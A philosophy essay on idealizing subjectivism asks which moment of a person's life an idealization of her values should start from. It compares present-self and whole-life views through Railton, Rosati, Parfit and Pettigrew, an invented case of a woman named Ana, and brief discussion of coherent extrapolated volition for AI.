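# Which Moment of a Person's Life Should an Idealization of Their Values Start From?

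## What idealization is and why it needs a starting moment

On subjective accounts of well-being, a thing is good for a person because she wants it or has some similar attitude towards it. People often want things they know little about, so the most influential of these accounts rely on what she would want after some improvement, such as learning the relevant facts or taking time to reflect. This improvement is called idealization, and an idealization procedure is a specified way of carrying it out, whose output settles what is good for her. The procedure has to start from the person as she is at some particular moment, and people's values shift with age, mood and experience. Starting from a woman at 20 may therefore give a different answer than starting from the same woman at 60.

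### Mistaken wants

A person's actual wants can be a poor guide to what would benefit them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy, so getting what she wants would do her no good. Ignorance can also keep people from wanting things they would enjoy. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may feel no desire for it and yet love it once he tries it, so his present indifference doesn't prove that pineapple would do nothing for him.

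One could respond by setting aside what people want and listing things that are good for everybody. Many philosophers resist this because of an idea in Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986), that whatever is intrinsically good for a person must connect with something he would find at least a little attractive if he were rational and aware. Anything else would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, describes a woman whose job feels meaningless, whose family manipulates her and whose religion only shames her. Insisting that work, family and faith are still good for her seems to miss something about her.

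Philosophers disagree about how much this thought requires. On a popular reading, a thing can be good for a person only if she values that very thing. Fanciullo finds this too strong, because infants and cats fare well or badly without valuing anything, and proposes that the person need only have some positive feeling in connection with the thing. Hedonists and defenders of objective lists can also accept this weaker constraint, so it does not establish a subjective account, though it does explain the appeal of one. Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, traces desire-based accounts to a closely related intuition, that the ends by which we judge the success of a life must not be completely alien to the ends of the person living it.

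Idealization is an attempt to have it both ways, with the mistakes gone and the person still there.

### The ideal advisor

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, retraces how philosophers moved from plain wants to the idealized wants that most of the later debate is about. Suppose a thing is good for me if I want it. Then a drug with terrible long-term effects is good for me if I want it without knowing about those effects. So we ask instead what I would want if I had information about the thing and its consequences. Information is of little use to someone who cannot understand it, so we add the capacity to understand it. A description of a film may not tell me what watching it would do to me, so perhaps we also add experience of all the lives open to me. The improved person is now very different from the original. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer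 whose improved self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. That self's desire to solve hard problems has little to do with what makes a good life for the labourer.

Railton's solution is to ask the improved person for advice. He holds that a person's good is what he would want himself to want, or to pursue, if he considered "his present situation" while "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and free of errors in his thinking and choice of means. This is the best-known full-information account, meaning one on which a person's good is what she would want for herself if she were fully and vividly informed. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls the imagined person who has this information the "Ideal Advisor". Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, says that to ask what is good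 for me is to ask what my fully informed self would have me pursue.

In *Moral Realism*, also from 1986, Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels wretched and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with complete knowledge of Lonnie's body, history and surroundings, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. The question has to be what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, rather than what he wants for himself, because the two can differ. For example, Lonnie-Plus has no use for more information because he already has all of it, but Lonnie could use some.

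Versions of idealization differ in the information they supply. Murphy (1999) points out that Henry Sidgwick and Railton require perfect or full information while Richard Brandt requires only established facts, and that Railton alone of the three appeals to wants about wants. Some critics doubt that the idealized advisor could give advice at all. Shemmer objects that an advisor who does not share the person's goals needs some standard for turning his own wants into advice. That standard cannot be benevolence, because benevolence means promoting the person's well-being, which the account was supposed to explain. Rosati doubts that one advisor could fully appreciate very different lives and still have a stable personality with which to prefer one of them. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

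A more basic challenge, which Sobel takes from David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005), is that a subjectivist has no good reason to idealize at all. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because there is a correct time whatever the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, there would be nothing to improve. By the same reasoning, if wanting things makes them good, there is no reason to correct the wants. Sobel answers that idealization does have something to get right, namely what each option would really be like. A want that rests on a false picture of something is not quite a want for the thing as it is. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we might have her rinse the taste of toothpaste from her mouth, make sure she is equally hungry for each flavour, and vary the order in which she tries them. We can do all this without any prior view of which flavour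 she should like best.

This seems a good reason to give people information, but it doesn't settle which moment's tastes to start from. After rinsing away the toothpaste, the taster still has the palate she has that day, and when she was eight she may have liked something she now finds sickly. Giving up idealizing wouldn't help either. Donald Hubin, whose proposal Sobel also discusses, would keep a person's actual intrinsic wants and use information only to correct her choice of means, but she has different intrinsic wants at different times.

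### Good for her, or valuable relative to her

A person can have reason to care about things that are not good for her, and idealizing subjectivism is the wider view that covers these too. It holds that a thing is intrinsically valuable relative to a person just in case, and just because, she would have the right sort of evaluative attitude to it (wanting it, caring about it, endorsing it) after an idealization procedure. "Just because" means that this attitude is what makes the thing valuable. The attitude and the value would also go together if ideally informed people merely noticed a value that was there anyway. "Relative to her" means that the value gives her reasons to act, and perhaps gives nobody else any.

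A full-information account of well-being is narrower. Sobel treats a person's own well-being as one powerful source of her reasons among others, so a well-informed person may still sacrifice herself. A daughter who gives up two years to nurse her father may do what is most valuable relative to her while making her own life worse. Both ideas need a starting moment, but they may not need the same one. A person's comfort later in life is plainly part of her well-being, but it is less clear whether her later politics should govern what she campaigns for today.

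Writers on artificial intelligence have used the same device. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as an objective for a friendly AI. CEV is the set of desires on which people's wishes would converge if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

### Where the starting moment comes in

A time-slice is a person as she is at one moment or over a short period, with the values, beliefs and mood she has then. Let s be a time-slice, p an idealization procedure, and f(s, p) the values that result from applying p to s. The starting point is whatever we put in for s, usually one time-slice but possibly a set of them.

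Much of the literature picks a starting moment without discussing the choice. In Railton's formula, the advisor contemplates the person's "present situation". Sobel describes the full-information account as one that "takes an actual agent as she is" and then improves her information. Railton does tie a person's good to a time in a footnote to *Moral Realism*, where he says that a thing is good for A at time t if it would satisfy an interest of A's whose basis exists at t. That basis includes A's tastes at the time and his ability to acquire new ones. Railton adds that the way interests evolve raises issues he cannot go into there.

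Choosing a starting slice is a problem when f(s1, p) differs from f(s2, p) for two slices of one life and the same p. If every slice led to the same output, any starting slice would do.

In an invented case, Ana is 45 and has to choose between a post abroad (A) and staying near her family (B). Her feelings about the two have changed over the years and will change a little more. Her strength of preference, on a scale from 0 to 10, is as follows:

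| Ana's age | Post abroad (A) | Staying near family (B) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9 | 2 |
| 45 | 4 | 7 |
| 70 | 3 | 6 |

If full information left these preferences unchanged, a procedure that started from Ana at 25 would send her abroad, and the same procedure started from Ana at 45 or 70 would keep her at home.

The common scale is a substantial assumption. It means that a 7 at 45 stands for a stronger preference than a 6 at 70, and that a 9 at 25 stands for a stronger preference than either. Nobody can check this by comparing Ana at the three ages side by side. Rosati cites Allan Gibbard's defence of a nineteenth-century view, which he finds in Sidgwick among others, that comparing strengths of preference is as much of a problem within one person as between two people. If that is right, comparing the numbers across Ana's ages is as problematic as comparing them across three different women.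 Ana's preferences would still conflict without a common scale, since she ranks A first at 25 and B first at 45, but the scale matters once somebody tries to weigh one age against another.

Changes in a person's circumstances are not part of this problem. Ana at 70 may have bad knees, which would make a post abroad a worse prospect for her then, but Railton's date already accounts for that. Lonnie, for example, needs clear liquids on the day he is dehydrated, whatever he needs the week after. To compare starting points fairly, we have to ask every slice the same question, which is what Ana should do at 45, in her circumstances at 45.

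The order in which information arrives can also affect the result. Someone might read the same two books in a different order and end up with different convictions, and Railton grants that it is "a big 'if'" whether order is unimportant in the end. Here the slice stays the same and the procedure varies, so f(s, p1) differs from f(s, p2). A person's idealized values could depend on the procedure without depending on the slice, or the reverse.

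Other changes of value come from new information. In Railton's continuation of the story, Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse, then happens on some 7-Up and feels better. After more trips like this, he comes to want clear liquids whenever he is ill abroad. The early and late Lonnie want different drinks, but the late Lonnie has only learned by trial and error something Lonnie-Plus knew from the start, so idealizing from either of them gives the same advice. Similarly, if Ana became less keen on the post because she found out that such posts are mostly paperwork, idealization would give the 25-year-old that information too, which might be enough to lower her 9.

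Suppose instead that Ana came to care more about being near her family, and that nothing she learned in those twenty years would have changed her mind at 25. Then the procedure has no relevant ignorance to correct in her at 25. Changes like this, which come from ageing, mood or a shift in what a person cares about, are the ones that could make the starting moment matter. We can't tell from Ana's scores which kind of change hers was.

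In practice the two kinds come mixed. Railton offers, as a case of learning from experience, a worker newly promoted from the shop floor who is less inclined to respond to grievances than he had once wanted managers to be. Some of this change may well be learning, since the man has discovered what managing involves, but he also has a new position to defend. With full information, he would have known what managing involves while still on the shop floor, but he would not necessarily have acquired the new loyalties.

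Suppose that some of the difference between the Anas survives full information. There are five main views on where to begin. The present-self view starts from the person as she is when the question is asked, here the 45-year-old who leans towards staying. The whole-life view gives some weight to every time-slice of a life, so the 25-year-old's 9 still counts for something. The competent-moment view starts from the time-slice best placed to judge, whether earlier or later than now. The preferred-self view starts from the self that Ana would, on reflection, choose to be or to answer to. The phrase "more the people we wished we were", which LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes in describing CEV, leans towards this view. The no-privileged-start view is that none of these selves has authority over the others until Ana gives it some.

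## The view that idealization starts from the present self

Ana is 45 when she asks whether to take the post abroad, and she will still be 45 when she answers her employer. On the present-self view, what is valuable relative to her at time t is f(s_t, p), where s_t is her time-slice at t. Her other time-slices are not direct inputs to the procedure.

A person's past and future can still count indirectly on this view. If a 45-year-old wants to honour a plan she made at 25, or dreads being lonely at 70, the idealization starts from those concerns along with everything else she cares about. How much her past and future count then depends on what she would now want after idealization, so the view doesn't imply that she should live for the moment.

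### Why the present self might have authority

The present Ana is the one who has to act on the answer. Suppose a friend urges her to go abroad because she wanted it so badly at 25. Ana remembers the wish and has all the relevant facts, but she feels nothing for it now, so her friend is offering her a reason she used to have. Telling a young drummer to sell his kit because he will prefer quiet evenings at 60 has much the same defect, since he may believe the prediction and still not care about it. Railton's worry about a conception of someone's good that is alienated from that person seems to apply between different times in one life too.

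Rosati raises a similar worry about ideal advisors, which Norlin summarises. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor must be able to empathise with the friends to understand how uncomfortable this makes them. The woman may be unable to do that, so she may not care what her advisor wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate would want it. An advisor based on Ana at 70 could be just as alien to Ana at 45, however well informed the advisor is. Norlin leaves open whether real people would be indifferent to their advisors, since he considers this an empirical question. If Ana at 45 does care what she will think at 70, the present-self view already takes that into account.

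MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, defends the underlying claim about reasons, that a value can justify an act only while the person holds it. If wanting an end is what justifies taking the means to it, the justification disappears when the person stops wanting the end, and a want they don't have yet can't justify anything.

The argument from alienation is weaker when the question is about well-being. In *Internalism and Prudential Value*, Hawkins (2019), like Fanciullo, requires only some positive response, but she ties it to a time. She proposes that something is intrinsically good for a person at a given time only if the person responds positively to it then, has a continuing attachment to it, or is unaware of it but would have responded positively had she known. The response has to come when the person has the good, which can be long after she makes the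 choice that leads to it, so the proposal does not support starting from the present self.

Hawkins's case of Martha shows the gap. Martha has regular bouts of serious depression, and between them she makes good art, partly because of the depression. A medication would end the depression and change her personality slightly. Her art would be much worse, but she could have healthy relationships that are impossible for her now, and succeed at other things. Suppose the medicated life is the best one open to her. Hawkins thinks it quite likely that an accurate description of that life wouldn't move the present Martha at all, even between bouts. But nothing in that life would be alien to her once she was living it.

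A defender of the present-self view can dispute that the medicated life is best for Martha. Even if it is, Hawkins's case concerns her well-being, whereas what is valuable relative to her is supposed to give her reasons to act. If a reason has to be able to engage the person who acts on it, the relevant person is Martha as she is before she takes the medication. So alienation supports the present-self view fairly well as an account of reasons, but much less well as an account of well-being.

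### Parfit's present-aim theory

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) gives the fullest statement of the idea that reasons are relative to a time. Parfit's present-aim theory concerns what a person has most reason to do. Its main rival, the self-interest theory, gives each person the aim of making his own life go as well as possible for him, with equal weight for all parts of his future. Parfit describes three versions of the present-aim theory, which differ in how much they allow us to criticise a person's desires.

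On the instrumental version, a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil his present desires, where "desires" includes intentions, projects and other aims. Desires for mere means don't count. If I want to join a library only to meet a librarian, and you introduce us, I have no unfulfilled desire left. Stronger desires count for more, though several weaker ones together can outweigh the strongest.

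The deliberative version replaces what the person wants with what he would want, "at the time of acting", if he knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were free from distorting influences. A fact is relevant if knowing it would change his desires. This is very nearly f(s_t, p), where t is the time of acting and p is ideal deliberation.

Parfit supports the critical version, on which some desires are intrinsically irrational and give no good reason for acting, and others may be rationally required. A set of desires can also be irrational, as when someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. If a person knows the facts, thinks clearly and has a set of desires that isn't irrational, he has most reason to do what would best fulfil those of his present desires that are not irrational. The critical version can also include his values, ideals and moral beliefs, and exclude desires he wishes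 he did not have.

Parfit's examples of irrational concern involve the timing of pain. One man cares about pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. Another man cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. He would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months' time over two weeks of pain in 11 months' time, because the three weeks count for him as one and a half. Neither man has a false belief. Parfit calls both patterns of concern irrational because they draw an arbitrary line and treat equally bad pains differently only because of when they occur.

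Parfit supports the present-aim theory by arguing that the self-interest theory is unstable. Defenders of the self-interest theory treat the difference between two people as supremely important and the difference between two times in one life as unimportant. Suppose Ana says that her sister's aims give her no reason to act, because they are not her own. A present-aim theorist can reply that the aims Ana will have at 70 are not her aims now. If she insists that reasons carry over from one time to another, a moralist can ask why they don't carry over from one person to another. Parfit compares defending the self-interest theory to fighting a war on two fronts, and claims that if it survives, the present-aim theory does too.

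Thomas Nagel thought that tying reasons to present desires had absurd results. As MacIntosh reports the objection, a person could have reason today to prepare for something she knows she will have reason not to do when the day comes, and no reason to prepare for something she knows she will want. Nagel thought this encouraged the false belief that her future self is less real than her present one. MacIntosh replies that such conflicts are rarer than they seem, because a rational person's present values limit which values she may acquire. She should keep a value unless replacing it would serve that value better. For example, if a man wants to be attractive to women but his wanting it puts them off, that desire gives him reason to stop wanting it.

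This reply has an awkward consequence for the present-self view. MacIntosh holds that later preferences are rationally permissible only if they descend from a person's first ones through revisions that did not work against the values being revised. At 25, Ana strongly wanted a life abroad, and she would have been more likely to have one at 45 if she had kept wanting it. If her values then drifted towards home for no reason that served the earlier ones, her present preference seems to fail MacIntosh's test. The reply therefore removes conflict between the slices partly by letting earlier preferences limit which later ones are permissible. This should trouble anyone who is drawn to the present-self view because they think a value justifies only while someone holds it.

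The critical version could answer Nagel's objection more directly by making concern for one's own future rationally required. Ana would then have reason to save for her old age even if she didn't care about it. But this reason would not depend on what Ana at 45 would want after idealization, so a subjectivist could not accept it. The more the critical version requires of people regardless of what they want, the less it matters which slice idealization starts from.

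### An AI that would change the people it serves

A practical argument for present values comes from discussions of AI alignment. On a forum, a critic of coherent extrapolated volition argued that a powerful AI would unavoidably influence which values people later came to have. It could not simply look up people's future values and serve those, because those values would depend partly on what it did. The critic concluded that an AI must use people's actual present values to decide which changes in their values to steer towards and which to steer away from. Any compromise between present and predicted values also gives up some of what people want today for the sake of a forecast that may be wrong. The critic admitted that relying on present values has many drawbacks, but saw no better option.

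This proposal uses no extrapolation and treats many apparent mistakes as conflicts between values that people already have. Someone may want a blue box because she thinks it contains a diamond, but the box will kill her. She also wants not to die, so an AI could keep the box from her without consulting an improved version of her. This is close to Parfit's instrumental version, in which her desire for the box would not count, because she wants the box only as a means.

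The argument is a good reason to distrust predicted values as a target, but it is less reassuring about present values, because those change too. A year after such an AI started work, it would have partly shaped what people valued. If it consulted whatever people valued at each moment, it could lead them to values they would have hated at the start, through small steps that were each acceptable to people at the time. It could avoid this by keeping to the values people had on the day it was switched on, but then people who later changed their minds for good reasons of their own would have to live by values they no longer held.

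### The moving present

Ana has the same problem without any AI. Suppose that on Monday she feels as usual and rates the post 4 and staying 7. On Thursday she has a row with her brother, and for a day her ratings are 6 and 5. By Saturday they are back to 4 and 7. She learns nothing new about the post or her family during the week, so there is no mistake for full information to correct. If we rerun the procedure at every moment, what is valuable relative to Ana changes on Thursday and is back to what it was by Saturday. Experiments on mood would have to establish how large such swings usually are, but even a small one can reverse a close decision.

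According to the present-aim theory, the values that count for a single act are the ones the person has when acting. If the employer wants a reply on Thursday, Ana's values on Thursday determine what she should say. The date is not arbitrary, since that is when she has to act, though one may find the result harsh on her.

Moving abroad, though, takes many acts. Ana might sign the contract on a bad Thursday, give up her flat on another, and decline to board the plane on a good Saturday. Each act would be right by the values she had at the time, but together they would leave her with no flat and no job, which she would not choose in either mood. Ana could try to prevent this by making a resolution on Monday, but on this view she may break it on Thursday unless she still cares about it then.

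Alternatively, we could always use Ana's values from one fixed date, so that what is valuable relative to her is always f(s_0, p), where s_0 is her slice on, say, the day the offer arrived. This would keep her plans consistent. But the original reason for starting from the present self was that it is the self who is asking and acting, and by June that is no longer the Ana of March. The March values are then past values, and if she has lost them, they can move her as little as her wishes at 25 do. The date is also arbitrary in much the way that Parfit's twelve-month line is, since the values of 2 March would matter less than those of 1 March only because of their dates.

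A defender might start from Ana's outlook over a month rather than at a single moment, so that the row with her brother has little effect. This seems sensible, but the defender then has to decide how long the period should be. A month is long enough to average out quarrels and colds, but it might take a year to average out a bereavement and ten years for the strain of raising small children. The longer the period, the closer the view comes to taking in her whole life.

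### Requiring a calm present

The usual fix is to start from the present self but discount her bad moments. Rosati does this with her "ordinary optimal conditions", which Norlin describes as being free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. According to Hawkins, they are the conditions in which most of us make judgments most of the time, and they exclude being asleep, drunk, delusional, clinically depressed or intensely emotional.

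Hawkins sets out Rosati's account as a test with two parts. Something is good for a person only if she would want her actual self to choose it, were she judging in ideal conditions and thinking of her actual situation as one she was about to occupy. She must also care, when in ordinary optimal conditions, about what she would want in those ideal conditions. She needn't be able to see why the choice is good, but her ideal self's judgment has authority only because an ordinary, calm version of her cares about it.

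For Ana this would remove Thursday and leave Monday and Saturday, which agree. It would not help choose between Monday and a day twenty years earlier when she rated the post at 9, because she may have been calm then too.

Someone also has to decide which conditions are optimal. Excluding drunkenness is easy to defend, because a drunk person adds badly and misreads contracts, and we can show this without taking a position on what she ought to value. Excluding distress is harder to defend. Suppose Ana's father has a fall, and for a week she is frightened and can think only of her family. She can still add, and she understands contracts as well as ever, but she gives her family much more weight than before. The calm Ana may say that fear distorted her judgment, while the frightened Ana may say that she had been complacent and that the fall showed her what mattered. If we let the calm Ana decide,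 we have already chosen her as the starting point. The selection regress begins here, because the standard for choosing a self has to come from some self.

Parfit notices a parallel difficulty in the deliberative theory. Its defender might say that nobody thinking clearly would prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of a finger. Parfit replies that if this is true by definition, the defender must already have decided which desires are irrational to define clear thinking. The same circularity could arise when "free of distress" and "free from distorting influences" are applied to emotions, because we would have to know which of Ana's concerns were distortions before we could say which conditions revealed her values.

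One could avoid this by taking "ordinary" in a statistical sense, as Hawkins's description allows. The authoritative conditions would then be the ones people are usually in, and nobody would have to judge which are best. But it is unclear why being usual should give a condition authority. Someone who has been anxious for most of her adult life would be in an unusual state on the day she finally felt calm, and many people would trust her judgment more then.

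Excluding depression is also uncomfortable in Martha's case. There are good grounds for it, since depression can stop a person from responding to nearly everything she cares about. But then only the Martha between bouts, who gets the good paintings, has a say about the medication, and the Martha who endures the misery has none. That may still be the best arrangement, but showing that it is would require an argument about which Martha should judge, and calling one set of conditions optimal doesn't provide one.

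### What kind of person to be

Another objection would apply even if Ana's moods never changed. Many large decisions are partly decisions about what kind of person to become. Rosati mentions choosing between a religious and a secular life, or between a life that develops one's intellect and one that develops one's empathy. Whichever life a person chooses, she will come to value some of what it contains. Rosati argues that full-information accounts handle such choices badly because they identify a person with her current motivational system, the whole set of desires, aversions and dispositions that move her now. She may hold personal ideals that conflict with it.

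Suppose a man has a quick temper and loves winning arguments, but would like to be gentle. If we ask what he would want with full information and his present character, he may want more arguments he can win. But he was asking whether to remain that kind of person, and starting from his present character seems to assume that he should.

Beaulieu (1997) replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that personal ideals are part of a person's motivational system. The man's wish to be gentle is one of his motives, so the procedure starts from it as well as from his temper. Given full information about what a gentle life would be like and how he could achieve it, he might well want his actual self to change. On this reply, an idealization can start from a person as he is without requiring that he stay that way.

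This does answer the charge that the account cannot address the question at all. A person may be dissatisfied with their present self, and MacIntosh's example of the man who should stop wanting to attract women shows in a different way that a person's present values can give them reason to replace those values.

This leaves open how much an ideal should weigh. If ideals count only by their strength as motives, the man's love of winning may easily outweigh his faint wish to be gentle, and his informed self will advise him to stay as he is. But he may think the wish deserves more weight than its strength gives it. Buss, in *Personal ideals and the ideal of rational agency*, holds that internalizing an ideal means assuming that it is really a good way to be. If that is right, the man regards gentleness as a standard for judging his other motives, whereas he can crave argument without regarding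 it as a standard at all. An account could respect this by letting ideals overrule conflicting desires, much as Parfit's critical version can ignore desires that a person wishes he did not have. That seems to me the best way to develop Beaulieu's reply, but it needs a reason for favoring the ideal, since people sometimes hold ideals that a parent or a church pressed on them, and are better off when their other desires prevail.

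Beaulieu's reply also assumes that the person already has an ideal. Someone torn between a religious and a secular life may not know which ideal to hold, and adding her ideals to the procedure will only reproduce her uncertainty. And if the man wants to be gentle at 45 but admired toughness at 25 and will admire it again at 70, his ideal also varies with the date.

Rosati also worries that becoming fully informed might change a person's motivational system so much that the resulting judgments would lose their authority for her. Beaulieu answers that the changes the account requires are beneficial. It is hard to see how he can say this without circularity. If "beneficial" means good for the person, he is relying on the notion that the account was supposed to explain. If it means that her present self would welcome the changes, we need to know whether her present self is the right judge of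 them. He could mean only that the informed person makes fewer mistakes. That is a reasonable claim about Lonnie and his milk, but it doesn't cover changes in what someone cares about that don't correct a mistake.

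## The view that it starts from the whole life

If a month of Ana's life is a better starting point than one bad Thursday, a decade might be better still, and her whole life might be better than a decade. On the whole-life view, Ana's wish at 25 and her likely wish at 70 help determine what is valuable relative to her at 45, even if she cares about neither wish at 45. We apply the procedure p to each slice of her life, which gives f(s1, p), f(s2, p) and so on, and then combine the results.

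### Why the date of a value might not matter

Many philosophers think it irrational to care less about a good merely because of when it comes. Sidgwick's version, which Velleman quotes in *Well-Being and Time* (1991), is that "a smaller present good is not to be preferred to a greater future good". In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates compares a near pleasure to an object that looks bigger because it is close. On the argument Pettigrew explains in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), giving up a larger pleasure next year for a smaller one today is as silly as paying more for the £10 note in someone's right hand than for the one in his left.

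Nagel's view that reasons are timeless is similar. If Ana will have a reason at 70 to want her family close by, she already has a reason at 45 to bring that about, whatever she feels at 45.

The whole-life view extends this to the values themselves. At 25, Ana wanted to go abroad at least as much as she wants to stay now, at 45, and both desires are hers. If the twenty years between them are the only reason to ignore the earlier one, ignoring it looks as arbitrary as caring less about pain that is more than a year away.

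The whole-life view goes further than Sidgwick's principle, though. Ana could be neutral about when good things happen to her and still judge what is good by her present values alone. At 45, she might mind a toothache at 70 as much as one tomorrow, because she now dislikes toothache at any age, yet see no reason why her politics at 70 should affect how she votes this year. Sidgwick's principle is about how she should treat her goods once she knows what they are, whereas the whole-life view is about what makes them her goods. Nagel's claim is closer to the whole-life view, but it fits future reasons better than past ones. Ana can prepare for a reason she is going to have, but it is less clear what she should do about one she used to have.

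Idealization gives the view some extra support. People usually justify not consulting their younger selves by saying that they know more now. This is a good reason in the case of beliefs, and Pettigrew accepts it, since a person's present beliefs should already reflect her earlier evidence. Someone who thinks that values are estimates of an objective value could say the same about values, and treat Ana's wish at 25 as an estimate she has since improved. A subjectivist can't say this, and if Ana at 25 still wants to go once the procedure has given her everything that Ana at 45 knows, the older Ana can't attribute the disagreement to ignorance.

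### A person as a group of selves

Pettigrew came to the problem after years of trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He thought that becoming a parent might change how much he valued being one, and he didn't know whether to consult the values he had or those he would acquire. He proposes treating a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the group, much as a chairwoman does for a committee. In a short post for Open for Debate, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he says that this picture has precedents in Hume and, on some readings, in the Buddhist doctrine that there is no unchanging self.

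A group can pool several things. Its members could compare their preferences between actions, or pool their beliefs and their utilities separately, where a utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome. Pettigrew pools only the utilities and takes the probabilities from the present self. The reason, as Burri (2022) explains in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, is that defensible present beliefs will already have taken the others into account. When the outcome of each option is certain, the value of an option a is

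V(a) = w1·U1(a) + w2·U2(a) + … + wn·Un(a)

where U1(a) is how much the person's first self values what a leads to, w1 is the weight of that self, and the weights sum to one. If the outcome is uncertain, we work out this sum for each possible outcome and average the results, using the present self's probabilities.

Pettigrew offers this as a theory of rational choice, and the selves in it are actual, not idealized. To get a whole-life view of idealized value, we can let U1 stand for the utilities the first slice would have after the procedure. We have been assuming that full information leaves Ana's preferences unchanged, so we can use her scores from the first section.

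### Adding Ana's scores and counting her votes

With equal weights, the post abroad gets 9 + 4 + 3 = 16 and staying near her family gets 2 + 7 + 6 = 15. (Dividing both totals by three, so that the weights sum to one, doesn't change the order.) On the whole-life view, Ana should therefore go abroad, even though at 45 she prefers to stay and at 70 she still will. Her 7-point preference for going at 25 outweighs her 3-point preferences for staying at 45 and 70.

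Suppose each slice first picks the option it prefers, and then we take a vote. Ana at 25 votes for the post, Ana at 45 and Ana at 70 vote for staying, and staying wins by 2 to 1. The only change is that we reduce each slice's scores to a single preference before combining them instead of after.

| Method | Post abroad (A) | Staying near family (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Add scores, equal weights | 16 | 15 |
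| One vote for each slice | 1 | 2 |
| Add scores, age 45 counts double | 20 | 22 |

Voting ignores how much stronger Ana's preference is at 25, when she prefers the post by 7 points, than at the other two ages, when she prefers staying by only 3. This seems a serious loss. If three friends are choosing a restaurant, and two slightly prefer one that serves nothing the third can eat, a majority vote is a poor way to decide. But voting doesn't require a common scale, and adding the scores does. If people tend to feel everything more strongly at 25 than at 70, adding the scores will let the young Ana win many disagreements just because she is young.

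One could try to correct for this by rescaling each slice's scores so that its favourite option scores 1 and its least favourite 0. With only two options, this is equivalent to voting, so staying wins again. The choice between adding and voting therefore depends partly on whether strength of feeling at different ages means anything, and we can't determine that from the scores.

The sum is also very sensitive to the weights. Doubling the weight of Ana at 45 puts staying ahead by 22 to 20, and any weight more than one and a third times that of the others is enough to put it ahead. Discounting the scores of Ana at 25 by 15 per cent, with the other two ages unchanged, also puts staying ahead. These numbers are invented, and a person whose ages all rank the options alike would not have this problem, but people would want help with close decisions between large alternatives.

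### A parliament of versions

Two writers on coherent extrapolated volition have suggested a less mechanical way of combining the slices. They wanted a way for an AI to work out a single person's extrapolated volition, and they borrowed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament. The AI would simulate many versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths of development. Some of these versions would then form a parliament, vote on her choices, and trade with one another.

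Trading votes lets strength of feeling count without a common scale. Suppose Ana's three slices also have to decide whether to spend her savings on a boat. Ana at 45 wants the boat by 7 points, while Ana at 25 is against it by 1 and Ana at 70 by 2. If they vote on each question separately, Ana stays near her family and buys no boat. But Ana at 25 could offer to vote for the boat if Ana at 45 votes for the post. Each gives up something she cares about less for something she cares about more, and neither needs to know how her points compare with the other's. Ana then goes abroad and buys the boat, and Ana at 70 loses both votes.

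This result depends on there being a boat to trade. If the post were the only question, Ana at 25 would have nothing to offer and would lose 2 to 1. What is valuable relative to Ana would then depend on which other questions happened to come up at the same time, which is strange.

The proposal's defenders can answer that they don't claim the parliament's decisions make anything valuable. They see it as a way for an AI to estimate what is valuable for someone, and an estimate can be useful even if it is wrong in places. They also think it meets Sobel's complaint that a person's idealized selves would give her conflicting advice, because the selves reach a single verdict by voting and trading. That may be good enough for an estimate. But idealizing subjectivism needs the procedure to determine what is valuable, and for that purpose it matters a great deal who the members are. The defenders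 concede that the parliament may need careful selection. For example, if most of the lives open to a person would drive her insane, a parliament chosen at random could be mostly insane.

### The abandoned wish to be a poet

When Parfit was young, he wanted most to be a poet, and this desire did not depend on his continuing to have it. In a passage that Pettigrew quotes, he asks whether that desire, which he later lost, gives him a reason to try to write poems now. Richard Hare asked a similar question about his boyhood ambition to drive a train, imagining being offered the job just as he was about to start a doctorate in Greek literature.

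A child who asks to have ice cream on Saturday presumably wants it only if she still feels like it on Saturday, so the whole-life view can let that want lapse. Parfit's wish had no such condition. If the date of a value is no reason to ignore it, his wish should still count for something, and most people find that hard to believe. A defender could say that it does count but that decades of caring about philosophy outweigh it. This reply works for Parfit, but it gives the wrong result for people who have changed recently.

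Blandine, one of Pettigrew's examples, spent years wanting to explore the emotional side of life by playing in a band. Two weeks ago she lost interest, and she is now committed to particle physics. Today her friends ask her to join their band, and a university offers her a place to study physics. If every month of her life so far had the same weight, she would have to join the band, and it might be years before her interest in physics outweighed her earlier one. One could reply that her future months count too, but then her decision would depend on a forecast of how long the new interest will last.

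Richard Brandt thought that such cases revealed a basic problem with the idea of maximizing the satisfaction of desires. It is fairly clear what would most satisfy a person whose desires stay the same, but he argued that "maximize" has no clear sense when desires change. It could mean satisfying the desires Ana holds for the longest time, the ones she feels most strongly at any time, or the ones she has when the outcome arrives, and these can conflict. Brandt also thought that past desires should not count. He wrote that we should think it "strange" for someone to decide partly by what he wanted ten years ago.

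The weighted sum answers the complaint about clarity, since V(a) is a definite number once we have the weights and a common scale. But the idea of satisfaction doesn't determine which weights to use, so Brandt can still object that we need to specify them.

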